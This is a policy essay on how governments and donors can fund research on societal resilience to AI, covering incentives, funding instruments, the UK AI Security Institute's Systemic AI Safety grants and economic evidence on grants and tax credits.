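# Policy Instruments for Encouraging Research on Societal Resilience to AI

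## Societal resilience to AI and why research on it is underfunded

Societal resilience to AI is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm and disruption from AI. The harm may come from people who misuse AI systems, for instance to write thousands of convincing fraudulent emails, or from failures in systems that people depend on. Research can make a society more resilient. For example, engineers can build software that finds and repairs security flaws, biologists can learn to spot dangerous genetic sequences in orders for synthetic DNA, and computer scientists can look for ways to tell generated videos from real ones. Most of the people who benefit from this research never pay for it, so companies do less of it than society would want. Governments and charitable donors use grants, prizes, legal duties and other policy instruments to encourage more of it.

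### The four functions

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI to which more than 100 experts contributed. They sort resilience measures by function. Resistance measures, taken before a shock, make it less likely or less severe. Absorption measures keep critical services running during the shock, recovery measures restore normal service afterwards, and adaptation measures change society so that the next shock does less damage.

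A hospital can resist hackers who use AI tools by requiring staff to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. If the hackers get in, it absorbs the attack by shutting off the infected section of its network while backup systems keep the wards running. It recovers by rebuilding its records from copies stored offline, without paying a ransom. The health system as a whole adapts when hospitals report incidents to a qualified body and others learn from them.

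Society resists a biological attack when DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Early-detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine absorb the outbreak, stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics speed recovery, and governments adapt by strengthening international biosecurity rules. The public resists synthetic media (AI-generated video, audio or text) better if it knows what AI can fake. Software that flags fakes in real time lets a platform absorb a wave of them and stay open. Correction notices to the people who saw the fakes help with recovery, and laws that hold the makers of undisclosed fakes responsible are a form of adaptation.

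The functions overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and several of these placements are debatable. But it matters more for policy that only some of the measures are research problems. Hospitals already know how to keep offline backups, for example, whereas there is no reliable way yet to detect synthetic video when its makers try to hide that it is synthetic. From here on, "resilience research" means research and development whose product protects society from AI-related harm without changing the AI model itself.

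### Measures outside the model

That last condition separates resilience from most of what people call AI safety. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two steps, which the paper calls capability-modifying interventions, change the model or limit who can have it. Measures at the later steps, which it calls adaptation, take the model and its spread as given and try to reduce the damage.

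Their worked example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email tailored to one recipient. An AI company can train its model to refuse to write such emails, or offer the model only through a service that it monitors. Others can still act at three later stages. A target company can keep its staff's names and contact details off the web, which makes the attack harder to launch (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise phishing and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval (defence). It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in steals misleading material (remedy). Jamie Bernardi's AI Resilience blog post on the same framework, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds insurance or compensation for victims to the remedies.

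Making AI models safer is not enough, partly because more and more people can build them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to figures collected by Bernardi and colleagues, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, users can strip the safeguards from any model whose parameters they can download, and other models may be stolen. Safeguards can also block legitimate uses, as when a model that refuses to discuss virology hinders students and vaccine researchers as well as the rare bioterrorist.

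Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches to the two halves of climate policy, cutting emissions and building flood defences. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance. Bernardi's blog post instead uses road deaths, which in the UK and elsewhere rose with the number of cars, then fell from around 1970 although traffic kept growing. The road example mixes the two approaches. Speed limits and drink-driving campaigns changed society, but seat belts, crumple zones and airbags changed the car, much as built-in safeguards change an AI model. Both kinds of measure probably reduced deaths, but the falling total doesn't show how much each contributed.

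### Why companies pay for too little of it

Suppose that a security tool costs $10 million to develop and that 50 organisations would each gain $2 million from using it, for a total benefit of $100 million. No organisation will pay for the tool alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $2 million. If all 50 split the cost, each would pay $200,000 and end up $1.8 million ahead. But each would do better still by letting the others pay and using the tool anyway, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody builds it.

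Bengio and colleagues make the same point in general terms, arguing that each party invests too little in resilience because the benefits are diffuse. A company can sometimes solve the problem by building the tool and selling it. At a price of 1, it needs only ten customers to break even. But it has to keep non-payers out and stop rivals from learning how the tool works, copying it for a fraction of the cost and undercutting the price. Economists use the term "spillover" for the benefit that reaches people who did not pay for the research. Spillovers are a nuisance to inventors in most industries, but they are often the aim of resilience research, since a method for recognising dangerous DNA protects the public best when every synthesis company has it, and a repair to widely used free software does the most good when everyone installs it.

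AI developers have more money than the 50 organisations and know the technology, but their incentive is weak for a different reason: they bear only part of the harm their products contribute to, as Bengio and colleagues note. Suppose a model leads to expected losses of 100 across society, of which its developer would bear 5 through lawsuits and lost customers. A project that costs 10 and prevents all the losses would leave society 90 better off, but a developer that funded it would lose 5. The developer would gain from funding it only if its share of the losses rose above 10.

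Jackson (2026) offers a counterargument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research institute RAND. He argues that accidents will be a normal feature of an economy full of AI agents, and that what counts in the long run is the benefit of AI minus the losses from accidents. A firm or country that copes well with AI accidents could therefore overtake one that got to powerful AI earlier. If he is right, organisations have a selfish reason to become resilient. But that reason is strongest for things an organisation can keep to itself, such as its own backups, well-trained staff and careful deployment. It is much weaker for research whose results a competitor can use immediately.

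Governments do not reliably fill the gap either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, cite pandemics as evidence in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward disaster relief more than preparation. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy, but the analogy is close for biological attack, which is one of the AI risks in question.

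### The instruments

Governments and donors have roughly four kinds of instrument. Push instruments fund research before anyone knows the result, while pull instruments reward results. Rules set requirements for companies or researchers. Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to fund prevention.

| Kind | Instrument | Who chooses the project | Who bears the risk of failure | When money changes hands |
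|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Research grant | Researchers propose, the funder selects | Funder | Before or during the work |
| Push | Directed programme or pre-commercial procurement (a contract to develop and test a product not yet on the market) | The funder sets the problem, contractors propose methods | Mostly the funder | In stages, during the work |
| Push | Research tax credit | The company | The company, less the credit | After the spending, whatever the result |
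| Push | Model credits (free or discounted use of an AI company's models) | The donor picks recipients, who usually pick the work | Donor for the computing, recipient for staff time | During the work, in kind |
| Pull | Prize | The funder sets the goal, entrants choose the method | Entrants | After someone wins |
| Pull | Advance market commitment (a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a specification) | The funder sets the specification, developers choose the method | Developers | When customers buy the finished product |
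| Rules | Technical standard, legal duty or condition of funding | The rule-maker sets the requirement, those under it choose how to comply | Those under the rule, and their customers | Compliance spending before and after the deadline |
| Liability | Damages and insurance | Companies and their insurers | Companies, insurers and any victims who go without compensation | Premiums before a harm, damages after it |

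Real programmes mix these types of instrument. A prize contest, which is a pull instrument, may include push funding by giving finalists money to keep working. A voluntary standard becomes effectively mandatory for a large customer's suppliers once that customer insists on it.

The column on risk matters because it shows who must bear the loss if a project fails. If the tool that costs 10 and is worth 100 has only a one-in-four chance of success, it is still worth attempting, because the expected benefit is 25. A funder who makes a grant pays 10 and gets a tool a quarter of the time. A funder who offers a prize must offer at least 40, since an entrant who wins one time in four would otherwise lose money on average. The funder pays the prize only if the tool is built, so the expected cost is again 10. But the entrant must find the 10 in advance and be able to afford to lose it. A large company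 can do this, but a university laboratory or a small charity usually cannot, however good its ideas.

A prize, by contrast, is better when a funder can describe the result exactly but doesn't know who will achieve it or how. In a young field, though, writing that description may be the hardest part of offering a prize.

### Four tests of whether an instrument works

A programme can look successful when it ends and still have done little, so it helps to ask four questions about each one. Did it produce an output, such as a working tool or a published method? Would that output have existed without the policy (additionality)? Do the people it is meant to protect use it (uptake)? And did harm fall as a result?

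The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose that the funder's 10 produces the tool, but there was a 30 per cent chance that a company would have built it anyway. Only 20 of the 50 organisations install it, and each gains 1 instead of the expected 2, because attackers move on to other weaknesses. The tool then yields 20, of which 70 per cent, or 14, can be credited to the policy. This is far below the expected return of 100. It still exceeds the cost of 10, but slightly worse results at each stage would have produced a net loss.

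Output is the easiest of the four to document, so funders tend to report it. Much resilience work seems to stall at uptake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, discusses watermarks, detectors and origin tags for AI-generated content. All of these are imperfect, and a determined person can remove a watermark. Yet the biggest barrier it identifies is that developers have not standardised the methods and built them into applications. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

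Harm is the hardest to measure. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. More harm would produce such a rise, but so would more use of AI or more diligent reporting. The count could therefore rise even if a defensive tool were working very well.

### How much evidence there is, and how much money

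Hardly any programme on resilience to AI has reached the fourth test. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI-related harm, and their examples of such measures come from precedents that did not involve AI. Some measures have a long record in other fields. Incident response is fairly mature in cybersecurity, and research on disasters, climate and health suggests that preparation reduces losses. Results from one place may not apply in another, because language, wealth and institutions affect what works. Systems also depend on each other, so a study of one system alone can overstate its resilience. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

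Bengio and colleagues compare known commitments to resilience with investment in AI. The commitments include a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, £4 million in seed grants from the UK AI Security Institute, and a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation that also covers curing diseases. The investments include $33.9 billion of private funding for generative AI in 2024 and $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

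Funding for resilience and investment in AI have both grown since. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. In September 2026 the company OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for water utilities, local governments, community banks and similar organisations (The Standard, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). That is a large sum, but it mostly helps people use existing tools. Meanwhile, private investment in AI grew by 127.5 per cent in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *The 2026 AI Index Report*, 2026). It reached $344.7 billion, out of $581.7 billion in total corporate AI investment (Stanford figures, relayed in Tech Jacks Solutions, *Stanford AI Index 2026*).

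The ratio of the $130 million to the $344.7 billion is about 1 to 2,650, but both figures are rough. The private-investment series leaves out publicly traded companies and what firms spend internally on research and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2026) explains for the generative part of the series. These omissions are enormous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Google's capital spending alone at more than $150 billion in 2025. Zaremba's $130 million includes work on the safety of AI models and research on how AI affects young people, so less than that goes to resilience research as defined here. But the $130 million comes from only one donor, and no one has added up what governments already spend on cybersecurity and public health, much of which also protects against AI-related harm.

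The case that resilience research is underfunded rests on incentives, the record with pandemics, and whether spending another million would prevent more than a million in harm. No one has good estimates of how much harm that spending would prevent. Even an exact ratio of spending on resilience research to spending on AI would not prove underfunding, because the two need not be equal, just as a country need not spend as much on fire research as on buildings.

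### Attempts to measure a society's capacity

If harm is hard to observe, researchers can try to measure how prepared a society is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from disaster research and sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability is the background conditions that expose a country to a risk, coping capacity is the means of responding right after a shock, and adaptive capacity is the policies that lower the risk over years. For cyberattacks, vulnerability would include a country's reliance on digital services, coping capacity would include the supply of security professionals and how quickly organisations patch software, and adaptive capacity would include the training of future professionals. For biological and chemical attacks, the equivalents might be population health, stocks of medicines and the screening of DNA orders.

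Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data and identified some plausible gaps, including in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and cybersecurity practice across government. They did not attempt an overall score. Without an ideal benchmark or the same exercise for other countries, they could not say whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their data were rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. For biological risks, they could use an index that publishes its component scores, but they found no equivalent for cybersecurity. They also list problems that more data would not fix, such as how to weight the indicators and how a snapshot can represent something that constantly changes.

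*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, examining how they strengthen or weaken the resilience of everyone else. A company adds to vulnerability when its product spreads into critical infrastructure, and to coping capacity when it gives customers monitoring tools that reveal a failure in time to respond. The paper assesses Microsoft as a test case, using the company's public documents. Such documents are a good source for what a company offers and promises, but they provide little evidence of how customers fare when an agent goes wrong.

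Neither exercise checked its indicators against losses in a real shock, so a better score is at most a sign of preparation. The individual indicators look more useful than the total score for judging policy instruments. For example, the rate at which hospitals install software patches, measured before and after a programme, would be a decent test of uptake.

### Resilience or limits on AI

Hardly anyone opposes better backups or vaccine stockpiles. People disagree about how much a society can rely on these measures, and whether it should also restrict AI development.

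Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to safeguards in models. The Singapore group's 2025 agenda had three parts, which were assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Casper and Mindermann's 2026 agenda added societal resilience as a fourth part, on the grounds that the growing number of misuse and malfunction incidents showed that prevention was not enough. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) goes further and recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy.

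In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (AI as Normal Technology, November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence. They write that the AI safety community endorses resilience in principle but puts most of its effort into alignment (making models behave as intended) and non-proliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands). They define resilience more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues do. They class securing a power grid as a "downstream defense" and use "resilience" to mean limiting the damage once such defences fail.

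Earlier in the year, Kapoor and Narayanan had set out the case against non-proliferation in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months. Restrictions therefore delay access by only a few months unless governments go as far as licensing every release and banning open models, and a single advance that makes training cheaper could undo even that. They cite automated bug-finding programs as a precedent for relying on resilience instead. These programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defence.

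The precedent is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet. They also accept that schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the capacity to defend themselves. Defenders benefit from a shared tool only if they have the staff to act on what it finds. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is poorly equipped to deliver resilience, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restrictions on AI companies need only the executive branch.

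David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who runs a non-profit on AI risk, would put preventing human extinction ahead of building resilience, since a society can't recover from extinction or adapt to it. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless we change course, and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. He therefore wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and believes that other measures may lower the risk but not to an acceptable level.

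If Krueger's probabilities are roughly right, his conclusion about priorities is hard to avoid. His short essay does not defend them at length, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan reject them. It also leaves open what a society should do about existing AI, which a ban on more powerful systems would not remove. Conversely, the point about the months gained by restrictions does not answer someone who thinks that what comes after those months will be fatal. The dispute depends mostly on two estimates that research on resilience does not settle: the chance of a harm from which nobody recovers and how long a ban would hold.

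Another concern is who pays. Simons and colleagues observe that technology companies have adopted the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. Used this way, the word can make the spread of AI sound inevitable and leave the people it affects to adjust. This concern is strongest where public grants or voluntary donations replace duties on developers. Developers bear more of the cost when a government uses rules or liability to get the research done.

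## Research grants in the UK's Systemic AI Safety programme

The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants are a good test of research grants as a policy instrument, because the government created them specifically to make society more resilient to AI. Ministers offered researchers up to £8.5 million at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. FE News' *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5M research funding set to break new grounds* reproduces the announcement, which gave the example of a project to curb the spread of fake images by targeting the platforms that carry them rather than the models that generate them.

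The AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the programme. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials. The original call, the UK Government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), invited proposals from researchers in any field. Applications formally opened five months later, in October. By then the government had split the money into phases, according to the UK Government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. The remaining £4.5 million would follow in later phases, for which the government gave no dates.

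### How AISI chose the projects

*Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), AISI's set of answers for applicants, defines systemic AI safety as efforts to protect societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI. The institute wanted studies of how society might be vulnerable over the following two to five years, new data on those vulnerabilities, and tests of possible remedies.

The project lead had to work for an eligible UK university, business, charity or public body. Foreign partners could join and receive up to 30 per cent of the money. Recipients kept the intellectual property, but they had to make every reasonable effort to spread their findings and had to release any software under an open-source licence. The open-source requirement suits resilience research, which does the most good when anyone can use the results.

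The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK organised the review. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The Seoul announcement had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as a partner, but AISI mentioned only EPSRC and Innovate UK in its later answers to applicants. The Turing Institute later won one of the grants.

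The programme received more than 300 applications. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI picked the final 20. Fewer than 7 per cent of applicants won grants. The first cut was quick, as UKRI expected each reviewer to spend about three hours in total, according to its call for reviewers, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024). For 150 reviewers, that is about 450 hours, or roughly an hour and a half per application, divided among everyone who read it.

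AISI had warned applicants that it might use partial randomisation at this stage, choosing among some of the applications by lottery. This is reasonable when reviewers can't reliably tell the 80th best proposal from the 100th. It would also have made the programme easier to evaluate, because chance alone would have decided which of the applicants in the lottery advanced. AISI didn't state in its account of the selection whether it used a lottery.

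The winning projects cover areas including healthcare, courts, telecoms, driverless vehicles, hazardous industries, and smart glasses and other wearables. Not all are resilience research in the sense used here. Five of the 20 titles concern how AI agents behave or make decisions, which is closer to making the AI itself safer. None mentions biological threats or the automatic repair of software, two areas where a society might want protection most. This is partly because AISI set a very broad scope and chose among the ideas that researchers sent in, so it could not ensure that anyone worked on a particular gap.

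### What the projects produced

The clearest policy output came from a project at the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security on AI-generated disinformation after terror attacks and other emergencies. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes the resulting report. The researchers interviewed 25 experts, simulated a security incident and reviewed earlier work. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role, including the Southport murders in England and the attack at Bondi beach in Australia. The tactics included deepfakes, networks of automated accounts, and attempts to plant false material in the sources that AI models learn from.

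The team recommended that the government set thresholds for when such activity requires a response and agree in advance how AI companies will share data. It also wanted chatbots to display prominent warnings when people ask about unfolding events. These proposals are sensible, but their effect depends on ministers, companies and regulators who have no obligation to act. The list of 15 crises also doesn't show how much calmer any of them would have been without AI.

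The researchers looked for an audience before they finished. *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025* (Stockwell, 2025) drew on the project to advise the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, about AI-generated falsehoods during that year's conflict between Israel and Iran. After the project's report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, was published, it was cited in *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article on fabricated war footage. A government adopting one of the thresholds would be much better evidence of uptake than either of these.

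A second project, led from Oxford, McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila, produced *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for predicting whether a website is credible. Most automated methods examine one claim or article at a time, whereas *CrediBench* represents the web as a network of sites connected by hyperlinks. Each monthly snapshot contains at least 45 million sites, about a billion links and the text of the pages. A program trained on this data can use what a site publishes, which sites it is connected to and how both change over time.

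The team tested the idea in two ways. In the first test, the program predicted experts' quality scores for news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.107, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. In the second, it classified sites as credible or not credible, and accuracy rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

The 85 per cent in the second result mostly reflects an ability to spot phishing. About 98 per cent of the 662,575 labelled sites come from collections used to detect phishing sites. When the team tested programs on every kind of site, one trained only on the misinformation labels got 47 per cent right, which is worse than a coin toss, while one trained only on the phishing labels got 76 per cent right. Spotting phishing is also useful, given how much AI helps people write fraudulent messages, but the improvement on news scores is a better guide to whether the method can help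 with misinformation.

Anyone can download the data and the code, so the project met the programme's condition on openness. It is harder to judge how much the grant added. Kondrup and colleagues thank AISI and EPSRC for the grant, but also an EPSRC fellowship, an EPSRC research hub, two Canadian funders and two providers of computing. The acknowledgements don't show whether the AISI money made the project possible or made a project that was already happening somewhat larger.

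In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, the leaders of two other Oxford projects described work at an earlier stage. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi planned to find ways to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, such as by sending emails or making bank transfers. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang planned to build software that helps people through hard choices, where no option is simply better than the others. The article lists no publications from either project.

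AISI does not appear to have published a full list of what the 20 projects produced. At least two have delivered something that others can use, which is a respectable start for grants of this size. There is essentially no evidence on whether the outputs would have existed without the grants, how many people use them, or whether any harm has decreased.

### The missing second phase

The first phase was meant to prepare for a bigger one. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists three goals: to understand the risks in key sectors, build a research community, and identify promising measures to promote in later phases. UKRI told prospective reviewers to expect "future rounds with more substantial awards". AISI's main criteria for the first phase's success included finding good directions for larger grants.

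As of early December 2026, no larger awards seem to have followed, and AISI has not announced a second phase. Nor has it published an evaluation of the first phase, although most of the 12-month projects should have finished by now. Nobody else appears to have evaluated it. It is unclear what happened to the other £4.5 million. In March 2025 AISI launched a separate £5 million scheme with some of the same themes. This may have replaced the second phase, but the government's launch announcement doesn't connect the two.

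An evaluation would be fairly cheap. AISI knows which 62 applicants reached the expert panel but were not funded. It could ask them whether they carried out their projects anyway, with whose money, and how much smaller or later the work was. The more of these projects that went ahead, the less difference the grants probably made. The comparison would be imperfect because the successful applicants were presumably somewhat better, but it would be far more informative than counting their publications.

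### AISI's other grants, and its own budget

The £5 million Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. According to the UK Government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, it covered the protection of critical systems, but also human control of advanced AI and the prevention of misuse. It prioritised work that would not happen without the grant. This is the right criterion, though applicants have an incentive to claim they meet it.

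AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes the fund's priorities that are more related to resilience, which are excessive reliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. These are much more specific than the call for the systemic grants. AISI's *Grants* explains that shortlisted applicants also worked with a member of the institute's staff to refine their proposals. This gave the institute more influence over the content.

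At first the fund paid recipients only when they completed a project. After three months and over a hundred applications, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears because applicants had complained about cash flow. Under the original rule, a small charity would have had to pay its researchers from its reserves for months, so the grant would have worked much like a prize. Applications closed on 1 August 2025. The notice from Contracts Finder (2025) names no recipients, so it doesn't show how much of the £5 million went to resilience.

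The Alignment Project, AISI's largest grant scheme, funds research on alignment, not resilience. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charitable funders. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, with £5.6 million of that from OpenAI.

| Scheme | Total | Per project | Who could apply | Main purpose | Applications and awards |
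|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5 million announced, £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | UK-led teams, including businesses | Protecting society and infrastructure | Over 300 applications, 20 awards |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Security and control of AI, with some resilience | Over 100 applications in three months |
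| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from companies and donors | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers worldwide | Making AI behave as intended | Over 800 applications, 60 awards |

The Alignment Project is nearly seven times as large as the first phase of the systemic grants. This ratio overstates the government's preference for work on models, because much of the project's money came from outside the government. But it does suggest that alignment research attracts partners more easily than systemic safety research. AI companies can use alignment research in their own products, while a better response to disinformation after a terror attack mostly benefits other people.

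The Alignment Project has also had trouble with continuity. In February 2026, the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. AISI's website *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to run other academic grant schemes.

Just before the October 2026 Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, 30 times the first phase of the systemic grants (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury assigns the money to AISI's testing and research and to developing technical standards, and gives no figure for grants to outside researchers. Some of it may still pay for resilience research, since AISI has its own Societal Resilience Team, which studies how people use AI and tests possible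 safeguards. However, the full £120 million should not be counted as new grant money, still less as money for resilience.

Other parts of the package come closer, including £65 million to strengthen monitoring of biological threats and develop medical countermeasures, and a £25 million challenge fund for companies working on AI and cybersecurity. The government seems to be moving from small grants for whatever researchers propose towards larger sums for named problems.

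### Whether small grants work

It's hard to tell from the winners' achievements whether a grant programme works, because a competent funder picks people who would have done well anyway. Economists get around this by looking for cases where something close to luck decided who got the money.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) estimates the effect of US Department of Energy grants on small technology companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally good, so if those just above it do much better afterwards, the grant is the likely reason. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. An initial grant of about $150,000 nearly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent. It also led to more patents and revenue, and it helped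 most where companies found it hard to raise money.

The department also made second-stage grants of about $1 million, which had no detectable effect on venture capital. Howell argues that the first grant worked because it paid for a prototype or a similar test, which showed investors whether the technology was any good. The second grant added little because investors already had that information.

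AISI's grants are about as large as the first-stage grants Howell studied, so the study is encouraging about the seed phase. The missing second phase probably matters more here than it did for the US energy companies, because private investors took over from the government there in the hope of making money. Investors have no such reason to fund a set of thresholds for responding to disinformation, or a dataset that anyone can download for free. If a resilience project works but has no product to sell, a government or a donor has to pay for the next stage.

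Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which more closely resembles AISI's grants to universities. Committees of scientists score the applications in each scientific field, and separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, then fund as many of the top-ranked applications as their budgets allow. Because of how the NIH combines scores from different committees, two equally good applications can end up on opposite sides of the funding cutoff. Some areas of research therefore receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with their merit, and the economists compared how many patents companies later took out in areas with and without it.

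An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 more private-sector patents. About half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for. This supports the value of public research in general, but it is less encouraging for a funder with a specific aim, since much of the benefit falls outside that aim. An evaluation of the systemic grants that measured only improvements in hospital safety or crisis response would miss part of what they achieved.

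Counting patents would reveal little about AISI's programme. At the NIH rate found in the study, £4 million (somewhat over $5 million) would yield one or two patents, too few to distinguish from chance. Recipients who must publish their software as open source also have less reason to patent anything. Use of the tools would be a more appropriate measure.

Some problems also need more money than a £200,000 grant provides. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists which areas of AI reliability and security research would make significant progress with an extra $10 million over two years. The specialists thought many would, including monitoring AI agents. However, they rated eight areas as highly important but unlikely to make significant progress with that sum. One was confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it. One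 of AISI's 20 projects, at Imperial College London, is about confidential AI systems, and it received at most about a fortieth of the $10 million. A small grant can still solve part of a large problem. The survey is also only a rough guide, because many areas received just three or four ratings, and it left out research on society.

### The cost of moving researchers into a new field

Another problem for funders of resilience research is the shortage of specialists, which is much less severe in energy and medicine. Someone has to persuade epidemiologists, power engineers or criminologists to leave the subject they know and work on AI.

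Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much funding it takes to attract scientists to a different topic. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers compared the topic of each call with the past publications of scientists who might have applied, and looked at how the decision to apply varied with the money on offer. Scientists whose previous work was close to the topic were much more likely to apply. Attracting scientists whose work was only slightly less related required a substantial increase in the funding they could expect.

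Scientists deciding whether to apply for a grant have to allow for the chance of being rejected. An AISI grant was worth up to £200,000, but only about one applicant in 15 got one, so an application was worth at most about £13,000 on average, before counting the work of writing the proposal. This may be enough for someone who already studies AI and disinformation, but it's a poor reason for a power engineer to spend a year learning a new subject, especially if there may be no grant to continue the work afterwards.

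The easiest way to fill a research programme is to fund researchers already working in related fields, and the UK portfolio seems to do this to some extent. Many of the project titles combine AI with an established academic specialism, such as image-based geolocation or the study of safety incidents. This may be the best use of £4 million, but it does less to create a new field than the number of projects suggests.

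To attract researchers from more distant fields, a funder can offer larger grants, accept a higher share of applicants, or guarantee several years of support to projects that meet agreed milestones. It can also pay for doctoral students, who have less to give up because they haven't specialised yet. All of these options cost more per project. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted research may be worth paying, since the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive.

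This is also why an unfulfilled promise of larger grants does more damage than the missing money alone. Researchers who changed subject because they expected a second phase now have to find another funder or return to their old subject. Others will be warier the next time AISI describes a small grant as the first step towards a larger one.

### Why a tax credit is no substitute

Governments can also support research without choosing projects. Under a research and development (R&D) tax credit, a company decides what to study, spends the money and then pays less tax. The company doesn't have to submit a proposal for review or compete for funding, and the government doesn't need expertise in the subject.

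Tax credits lead companies to do more research. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) studies a 2008 UK reform that let larger companies into the more generous scheme for small and medium-sized ones by raising the limit on a company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. Companies just below and just above the new limit were similar, but only those below it could get the better rate, so comparing them isolates the effect of the policy, as in Howell's study. The better rate roughly doubled the companies' R&D and increased their patents by about 60 per cent. Other companies working on similar technologies also produced more patents, so the credit generated spillovers.

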